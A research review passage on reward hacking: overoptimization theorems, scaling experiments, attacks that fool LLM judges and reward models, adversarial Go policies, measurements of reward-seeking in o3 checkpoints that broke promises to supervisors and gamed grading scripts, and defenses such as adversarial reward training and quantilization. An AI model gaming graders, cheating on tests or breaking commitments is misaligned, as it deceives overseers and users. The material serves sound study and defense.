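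### What happens when errors depend on quality

The reassuring theorem for light tails depends on the evaluator's error being independent of the response's true value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes Gaussian errors with variance 4 on responses whose true value is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre responses that the evaluator greatly overrates, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of 10.

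The paper gives the limit of the expected true value in this example as 0, but it is 1. The better mediocre responses need a slightly smaller error to reach a given score, and at extreme scores this advantage determines which responses remain. The example's point still holds, since the true value can no longer grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the chat model's texts were roughly Gaussian, but Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

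They then searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly, using an attack that repeatedly swaps tokens. The best sequence they found scored only about 2.2, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, but its average score would be less than 0.03 higher.

These results make extremely heavy tails unlikely for the two models, but they concern the score, not the error, which nobody can observe without knowing the true value. A sample of 16,000 texts also reveals little about responses that occur once in a million. Such responses can cause trouble even without enormous scores, as with the bounded judge that overrates French answers.

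Other researchers have found that true value falls when they optimize against reward models. Kwa and colleagues observe that this would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value, so they suspect that the errors depend on it. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain how well training against imperfect reward models has worked.

### How many times can the true value turn?

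In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how true value changes as optimization gets stronger. Their theorem, which covers best-of-n sampling and some related methods, states that for any bounded true value, the curve relating true value to optimization strength either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. If this were right, a developer who saw the true value begin to fall would know that it would never recover.

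The theorem is false in that generality. Rank all of the reference policy's responses by score, and suppose that those between the 50th and 90th percentiles have a true value of 1, as do those above the 99.9th. All others have a true value of 0. The average true value of the best of n samples is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The curve turns twice, rising from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falling to 0.05 at n = 45, and then climbing to 0.63 at n = 1,000 and 0.99 at n = 5,000. The published proof uses a theorem that limits how often an average can change sign, but applies it to a function that changes with n, which the theorem does not allow.

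A corrected version holds for best-of-n. Let r(u) be the average true value of responses at percentile u of the score, written as a number between 0 and 1. The curve for best-of-n cannot turn more often than r does. To see why, write the rate at which the average true value changes with n as

∫ r′(u) · (−ln u) · uⁿ du,

where r′ is the slope of r. As n grows, the factor uⁿ gives more and more relative weight to high percentiles. If r rises up to some percentile and falls after it, the falling part gains influence with every increase in n. Once it outweighs the rising part, it does so for good.

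When r turns at most once, the curve has one of the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues describe. True value can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking).

Khalaf and colleagues produced the third shape using 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest scores, where they made one rise as the other fell. True value rose and then fell as the number of samples increased. This r changes direction only once, so the corrected theorem predicts the result.

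For a real evaluator, someone has to measure r, and its top end matters most and is the hardest to observe. The best of 1,000 samples usually comes from the top 0.1% of responses, but a random test set of 5,000 contains only about five such responses.

### How much do the premises already assume?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* bases its claim of inevitability on a different kind of theorem. The paper represents quality as N separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and assumes the evaluator captures only K of them, with K smaller than N. The model being trained has limited effort to divide among the dimensions and responds at least partly to the evaluator. The paper concludes that the model will put too little effort into the dimensions the evaluator misses.

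The proof assigns each dimension an effective weight in the model's objective. For a dimension the evaluator covers, this weight is λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the dimension's true importance, r is the evaluator's weight for it, and λ is the evaluator's share of influence over the model. For a dimension the evaluator does not cover, the weight is only (1 − λ)w. The uncovered dimensions therefore have the lowest effective weights relative to their importance, and a model with limited effort moves effort away from them.

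For example, suppose clarity and accuracy matter equally, the evaluator covers only clarity, and λ is one half. With r = w = 1, the effective weights are 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. If quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort put into it, the model puts 80% of its effort into clarity and 20% into accuracy. The true value is about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best.

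Most of this conclusion follows from the choice of weights. If the evaluator adds weight to clarity but none to accuracy, it follows almost immediately that accuracy gets too little effort. The claim that K is smaller than N does not justify those weights. Suppose an evaluator outputs one number, equal to the true value of the response. The paper counts any single score as one dimension of feedback, so K is 1 and N can be arbitrarily large. Yet maximizing this score maximizes the true value, so there is no distortion.

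The paper considers a similar objection and replies that a single score can guide a model in only one direction, leaving all other directions uncontrolled. But the paper's own true objective is also a single number, a weighted sum of the N qualities, so improving a policy requires only a signal of which changes increase that sum. Whether the score weighs the qualities correctly cannot be determined by counting dimensions. Real reward models surely miss some things, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it.

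The paper also argues that distortion keeps getting worse as a model gains tools. If every pair of tools can interact, the number of quality dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, while developers' evaluation effort probably grows more slowly. The evaluator's coverage K/N then approaches zero. The paper cites its first theorem to infer worsening distortion from falling coverage, but that theorem does not show that distortion always rises as coverage falls.

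The square-root example shows that the loss need not grow as the evaluator covers a smaller share of the dimensions. If all importances and evaluator weights stay at 1 and λ at one half while the number of dimensions increases, the loss of true value is about 6% when the evaluator covers a third of them, 3.5% when it covers a tenth, and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. When the evaluator covers almost none of the dimensions, it can distort little, and the model mostly follows the true weights. The loss does grow if the evaluator's total weight stays the same and falls on fewer and fewer dimensions. Whether the loss grows therefore depends on how the evaluator's influence changes as its coverage shrinks, which the axioms don't specify.

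Skalse and colleagues describe an earlier theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with stronger premises and a stronger conclusion. In that theorem, a proxy that omits some relevant features can lead to arbitrarily low true reward if each feature has diminishing returns and becomes increasingly difficult to improve.

### No distance between inputs, and no concentration

None of these theorems uses a distance between outputs. Karwowski and colleagues measure distances between policies, as do Kwa and colleagues, who use KL divergence. High dimension is also unnecessary, since three possible answers were enough for a reversed pair of policies and for a true value that rises and then falls.

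Suppose someone shuffled the responses to a prompt, so that each combination of probability, score and true value belonged to a different text. The number of edits between a typical response and an overrated one could change enormously, and with it everything that the theorems about error regions describe. But the results of the theorems about optimization would stay the same, because shuffling each policy in the same way preserves its average score and average true value, as well as the angle between score and true value, the tail of the errors and the curve r.

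Like the mathematics grader described earlier, an evaluator with Gaussian errors can misjudge responses close to every response and still be safe to optimize against. Suppose it adds an independent Gaussian error to the true value of every response. A response of 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 50 million variants that differ in one token, and the evaluator overrates about 14 of them by more than five standard deviations. If the true values are also Gaussian, the expected true value of a response still rises in proportion to its score.

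## What happens when a policy searches a fixed evaluator?

Whether an evaluator is safe to optimize against depends on the errors among its highest scores, and we can't derive from theory how bad those errors are for a real evaluator. Researchers can measure them if they know the true value of the outputs a search selects. To get that value, some use a larger reward model in place of human judgment, and others use problems whose answers a computer can check.

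The geometric theorems predict evaluator errors within a few edits of ordinary outputs. Researchers seldom count edits, but their experiments often show how easily the original policy produces the outputs that the evaluator overrates and what those outputs look like.

### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true value. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then froze each proxy and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against it, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

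With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N;
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β, fitted separately for each method, describe how fast the gold score rises at first and how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it.

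The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats (about 150 samples), the gain would disappear at 16 nats (about 24 million samples). For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

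Larger proxies were harder to exploit. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

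Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how hard different methods optimize.

If the proxy's errors had been Gaussian and independent of the true value, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which holds for ordinary answers but not for extremely long ones. They did not test this explanation directly. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

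Best-of-N can only select from responses that the original policy writes, so its results show that the policy could already produce responses that triggered some harmful errors. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much farther from its starting point. Neither method's results show how many edits separated the overrated responses from typical ones.

The gold model was also a learned network with the same architecture as the proxies. If it shared some of their errors, the experiment counted those errors as true value, so optimization may have done more harm than the gold score showed.

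A similar pattern appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy itself on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure true value, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these algorithms too. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic curve in d did about as well. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in win rate, and smaller models relied more on length.

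### Replications with newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed policy and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any number of samples.

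This peak rose very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a line in ln M explained 99.0%, and a line in M explained 57.1%. The √(ln M) line fit clearly better than the ln M line only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added random noise that made a third of the labels wrong. It also held when they imitated reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by reweighting the 8,192 responses rather than training a policy.

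Their theory explains the slow growth. Suppose the true values of responses are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. The highest of m such values is usually about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain can therefore be at most

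σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

A separate limit of σ√(2K) applies to any policy that moves at most K nats. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the first limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues conclude that a developer should allow a KL divergence of about ln(pM), because moving farther brings little benefit and risks exploiting the proxy.

The theorem limits how much true value can be gained, but it doesn't imply that true value will fall. Its proof uses a proxy that scores each response at its expected true value given the comparisons. Maximizing such a proxy never lowers the average true value, so a decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured requires a worse proxy. The number of samples in the experiment was also chosen using the gold score, so the result shows what a developer could gain by knowing exactly when to stop.

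Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) used tasks with checkable answers in *Whether or Where?*, so they didn't need a gold model. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average response, and the six exceptions were all in programming.

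In three of the exceptions, selecting the highest score was worse from the start than choosing at random. The highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct less often than a random one, by 17.1 percentage points for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. For a fourth model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two samples and had fallen 5.9 points by 32.

These errors were common in the policies' ordinary output, since 32 samples were enough to expose them. They may also have been only a few edits from correct programs, because one wrong character can break a program. Gui and colleagues did not measure this.

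A model's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses did about as well as a statistic based on its top scores at predicting where limiting the number of samples would help. But in one simulated case, where the evaluator's errors were Gaussian but largest for the worst responses, true value fell even though the evaluator's ranking accuracy was 83%.

Small pools of responses can also miss rare errors. Suppose an evaluator is wrong only about the top 0.1% of responses. These errors can change the accuracy of the best of 32 samples by at most about 3 percentage points, but the accuracy of the best of 1,000 by up to 63. The good results in the other 59 combinations are therefore weak evidence about a much stronger search.

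Gui and colleagues ran a stronger search on two sets of mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each problem and four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, correctness showed no statistically clear decline with any of them. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answer, correctness on the harder set peaked at 4 samples and fell 6 points by 256. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and masked the question, correctness did not clearly decline, so the unusual format may have caused the failure.

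This comparison separates the evaluator's errors from the geometry of the responses. The 256 answers, and therefore the distances between them, were the same in every condition. Changing what the reward model received was enough to make the search harmful.

### Empty, constant and reworded responses

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) looked for evaluator errors without training a policy. It tested a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares each response with one from a reference model, the null model had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length. The researchers found the text through a deliberate attack using automated search, and it is far from anything a model would ordinarily write in answer to a question.

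Simpler responses can also fool an evaluator. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that judge whether a response is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The judges sometimes marked a response correct when it contained only a punctuation mark or a phrase introducing a solution. In the worst cases this happened about 80% of the time. Both general models such as GPT-4o and models trained specifically to check answers made this mistake.

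Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to write only the short openings of solutions, which its judge accepted as correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning found this error without anyone designing an attack. The responses were many edits away from complete solutions, because nearly the whole solution was missing. But the policy could reach them easily, since many ordinary solutions begin with such phrases and it only had to stop early.

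Evaluators also make errors closer to ordinary responses. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the inputs in a standard reward model test in ways that should not change which response is better, such as by rewording them. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some did worse than chance. The geometric theorems describe this kind of error, but a policy benefits only when rewording raises the score of a bad response.

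*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a nearby error did raise the score. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. Adding an apology takes only a few words, so a short edit could make the model overrate almost any response. This misleading pattern is enough to explain the error without concentration of measure.

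Learned shortcuts of this kind are especially easy to exploit because they work on many prompts. A policy that learns to raise its score on one question by apologizing can do the same on the next. The geometric theorems don't guarantee such a pattern, since the nearest error could require a different change for every response.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to bad play

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo in 97% of its games by leading it into positions that it misjudged. These errors were far from ordinary play, and human amateurs could easily beat the attacking policies.

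In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo's stones form a large ring, which the attacker gradually surrounds. KataGo treats the ring as safe and defends it too late. A strong human player can learn the method and beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

The attacker steers the game over many moves into a kind of position that almost never arises between strong players. KataGo can therefore play superbly on average and still have a serious weakness in such positions. Since people can understand and repeat the attack, the weakness is a general error in evaluating a type of position rather than a scattered error that depends on the exact placement of every stone.

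KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, but millions of these games did not remove the weakness, and it took a dedicated attack to expose it. The attacking policy learned by standard reinforcement learning and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A language model trained against a frozen reward model usually starts from ordinary text and has less direct access to its evaluator.

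### Does ordinary training lead to these errors?

Ordinary training found the evaluator's errors in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and in the collapsed run with the answer-checking judge. It could have done so by reinforcing high-scoring responses, without the policy representing the evaluator at all. A policy that reasons about its evaluator could look for errors more efficiently.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking means taking actions that score highly but that the designers did not intend, whereas reward-seeking means reasoning about what will score highly and acting on the conclusion. A program that learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even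 though it behaves as intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking. They studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and then checked whether its behaviour changed. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents implying, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents implying the reverse. If the two copies write code differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers did not state the preferences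 in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

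The tests on the o3 checkpoints used three harmless choices of coding style across 14 evaluations. Later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some evaluations but weak or uncertain on others. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

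The researchers then made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
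| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, gave a similar result.

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before reading the documents, so the documents did not have to introduce the behaviour. In another example, a checkpoint found a grading script in its working files and added a small, irrelevant piece to otherwise ordinary code because the script checked for it.

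Reward-seeking could therefore expose evaluator errors that are too rare for ordinary sampling to find. A policy that reads the grading script, or correctly guesses what the grader checks, can write an overrated response on its first attempt.

The experiment measured whose preferences the models followed, not whether they could discover unknown errors in a frozen reward model. Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to hack its rewards. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

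The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It did not find the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test explanations for why reward-seeking spreads in only some training runs. One possible explanation is the variety of the training tasks. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start.

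A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a policy has a separate trick for each environment and a general habit, working out what the grader rewards, that succeeds in all of them. In each environment, the habit starts a million times less common than the local trick. Training lasts 1,000 rounds, divided equally among the environments, and each round makes whatever succeeded 2% more common relative to everything else.

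With one environment, the habit and the trick grow equally, so the habit stays a million times rarer. With two, each trick grows for 500 rounds while the habit grows for all 1,000, which leaves the habit about 50 times rarer than either trick. With ten, the habit ends up about 55 times more common than each trick. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the habit works as well as the tricks and carries over fully from one environment to the next.

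The same pressure would favour a general habit of solving tasks as intended, if the graders reward it as much. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over honest work only where the two produce different outputs and the grader scores the reward-seeking one higher. Evaluator errors therefore affect which habits training strengthens, as well as which individual responses it reinforces.

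## Can a better evaluator or a weaker search avoid the problem?

The argument that training against a score must end in overrated outputs depends on five premises: the evaluator makes errors that raise scores, its errors are too numerous to repair, it stays the same while the policy changes, the search is strong enough to reach the errors, and the policy is optimized for a high score. Researchers have proposed ways to remove each premise, at least in part.

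### Correcting the evaluator during training

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a post for the research nonprofit FAR AI, Adam Gleave gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI is powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. By "solved" he means only that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. He accepts that human feedback collected during training can correct a reward model, but warns that a policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it.

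Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He granted that a strong enough search will defeat any reward model, but argued that developers don't need to search that hard against any one of them. Each round of human feedback only has to support a little more optimization, so the reward model only has to be accurate about what the current policy writes, not about every possible text. On this view, a lack of robustness just means developers need more human feedback to get the same result, and larger models have so far needed less.

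The judge that overrates French answers shows how this could work. Suppose one answer in a million is French, the judge gives French answers 10 points when they deserve 0, and no round of training makes any answer more than 10 times as probable. After four rounds, at most 1% of answers are French, and they lower the average true value by only about 0.1 points. If 1% of answers are French and people rate 500 after each round, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one French answer. They can then correct the judge before the error does much harm.

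A limit on KL divergence would not make the rounds this gradual, because 1.1 nats is enough to raise the probability of a set of answers from one in a million to 10% in a single round. The raters would still notice, but by then the policy would have learned to write bad answers.

Gleave partly agreed with Greenblatt, but his main doubt was how far each correction would generalize. A few corrections may be enough if the judge learns from the French answers that answers in any language need careful grading. But if it learns only about French, the policy may switch to Welsh next, and people may have to correct almost every error separately. In that case, Gleave said, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly. He also pointed out that models remained vulnerable after deliberate adversarial training, and he saw no reason why the accidental adversarial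 training that happens during ordinary training would work better.

Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about what happens when training rewards a bad output before anyone corrects the evaluator. Greenblatt expected such failures to be mostly harmless and to appear early enough that companies would have a commercial reason to fix them. Gleave worried that training might create a part of the policy that works against its developers, and that later corrections might conceal this part instead of removing it.

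Gleave suggested a way to avoid this. Developers could train a policy against the current reward model, collect human ratings of its outputs, and update the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier state and train it again, repeating the process until people approved of the result. The final policy would never have received a reward for the errors that the raters caught. He expected this to take much more feedback than ordinary training, and thought the amount of extra feedback would be a good measure of how serious the robustness problem is.

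In a later exchange, Gleave mostly agreed that for ordinary training on human feedback, the problem is how much feedback it takes. Both he and Greenblatt assume that people can recognise a bad output. Greenblatt treats whether they can as a separate problem.

### Training reward models on their own failures

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before a policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced Adv-RM, which trains a policy to attack a target reward model. That policy earns reward for responses that the target model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. They treat such disagreement as a sign that the response is bad.

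Three leading reward models were attacked, and people compared the resulting responses with ordinary ones. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave the higher score to the response people judged worse in 100% of cases, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B in 83% and Nemotron-4-340B in 79%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B to responses without punctuation.

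An older attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded in only 13% to 20% of cases. These replacements are the kind of small edit that the geometric theorems are about, so the errors close to ordinary responses were much harder to exploit than the more distant ones the trained policy found.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an adversarial one. They trained a new model on the enlarged data, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but this took about three times as much computation. In their controlled experiments, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later.

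The attack failed after two rounds, but errors may have remained. The method searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any response that both overrate. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the final policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, used the reward model to guide the search for its own failures. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to write bad responses. At each step it considers the policy's most likely next tokens and favours those that the reward model scores highly, which produces fluent bad text with a high score. It also searches for good responses with low scores. After retraining on corrections to 5% of the original data, the reward model was on average less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly more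 easily misled by capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the retrained model is robust in general, because nobody can generate every failure.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the reward model frozen and added a second network, the Auditor, to watch for exploitation. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. It learns by competing with a "Hacker" policy that tries to score highly without being caught. When developers then train the real policy, they multiply each score by the Auditor's estimate, raised to the second or third power. (This requires scores that are never negative, since multiplying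 a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees. Cheating on code means passing visible tests by a trick, such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating on code | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
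| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No safeguard | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did best on nearly every measure, using information that the score leaves out. Beigi and colleagues counted 303 exploits and only 2 genuine solutions among the coding responses that scored above 0.85, so no rule based on the score alone could have separated the two. The reward model's activations differed enough between exploits and genuine solutions that the Auditor misclassified only about 5% of each.

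However, the Auditor was itself frozen while the policy trained, so together with the reward model it formed a new fixed evaluator. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can withstand ordinary training because it learned against an opponent trying to evade it. Even so, the policy cheated on code almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning. The Auditor was also much weaker against kinds of exploit it had not trained on. An Auditor trained only on overlong answers could barely tell exploits in code from legitimate programs.

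The Hacker provides some evidence for Gleave's worry about lasting effects. Training it to cheat on code raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded it for sycophancy. Correcting the error it exploited in the coding task might not improve its behavior on the unrelated task.

### Go programs that were defended and beaten again

The most thorough test of repeated repair comes from Go. After *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* exposed KataGo's weakness to ring-shaped groups of stones, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the improved program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken, and its win rate rose to 92%.

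They also found a new attack that did not involve rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and won 91% of games. The developer added examples of the newer attacks to KataGo's training, but another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The defender usually learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time. But after the last round, the attacker trained once more and won 42% of games against the defender, even with the defender searching very deeply. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender used a shallower search, but only 4% when it searched eight times as deeply. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer,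 which processes the board differently, did not remove the weakness.

These results give some support to both Gleave's and Greenblatt's positions. Defending against any one attacker took little computation, and over the nine rounds the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. If a policy has to spend that much effort to find each new error, regular corrections might keep up with it. But the defender learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning how to tell in general when a ring of stones is in danger, which people learn easily.

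*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained two language models against each other, with one learning to write prompts that draw out harmful replies and the other learning to resist them. This cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that writes readable prompts, from 45.0% to 7.2%, and that of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients, from 61.6% to 25.3%. The defended model was a chatbot, not an evaluator, but the experiment again suggests that adversarial training makes errors rarer and harder to find without removing them all.

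### Searching less hard

If developers can't remove all of the evaluator's errors, they can limit how hard the policy searches for them, usually with a KL penalty. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the penalty reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 53.8%, but it also lowered the helpfulness score by 9.1 points. It limits good changes to the policy as well as bad ones. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, optimization can be wasted even with a KL penalty.

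Another option is to stop training before the true value falls. The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues requires a reliable limit on how far the score and the true value can disagree, which developers rarely have. They can instead ask people to rate the policy's outputs at intervals and stop when the ratings drop, but small drops take many ratings to detect. Developers need about 1,500 ratings before a fall from 60% good responses to 55%, and 1,500 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. The decline can also be sudden. Beigi and colleagues found that true performance in the coding task collapsed soon after the policy learned to exploit the tests.

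Quantilization, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor, guarantees a limit on average harm that does not depend on the evaluator's accuracy. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as responses written by careful people, instead of choosing the highest-scoring response. Because the selected fraction has total probability q, no response becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the trusted distribution. If harm is never negative and averages h under the trusted distribution, it therefore averages at most h/q after quantilization.

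Suppose one trusted response in a million is disastrous and q is 1%. Then at most one selected response in 10,000 is disastrous, even if the evaluator gives every disastrous response its highest score. If true values and the evaluator's errors are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, the selected responses still have an average true value 1.9 standard deviations above the trusted average. The same one-in-10,000 limit on disastrous responses applies to best-of-100 sampling.

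The guarantee weakens with repeated use. A million selected responses could include 100 disasters. If an agent chooses from the top tenth at each of six steps in a plan, a disastrous plan can become a million times as probable as it would be without that selection. Quantilization also rarely produces results that are extremely rare in the trusted distribution, even when they are good. With q at 1%, a brilliant proof that trusted people would write once in a billion attempts appears at most once in 10 million.

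Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asks where the trusted distribution would come from. Choosing uniformly among all possible plans would be unsafe, because many high-scoring plans might involve building something dangerous. A model that imitates people is a more natural choice, but Cohen and colleagues proved that even an idealised imitator can assign too much probability to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

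### Evaluators that mistrust unfamiliar outputs

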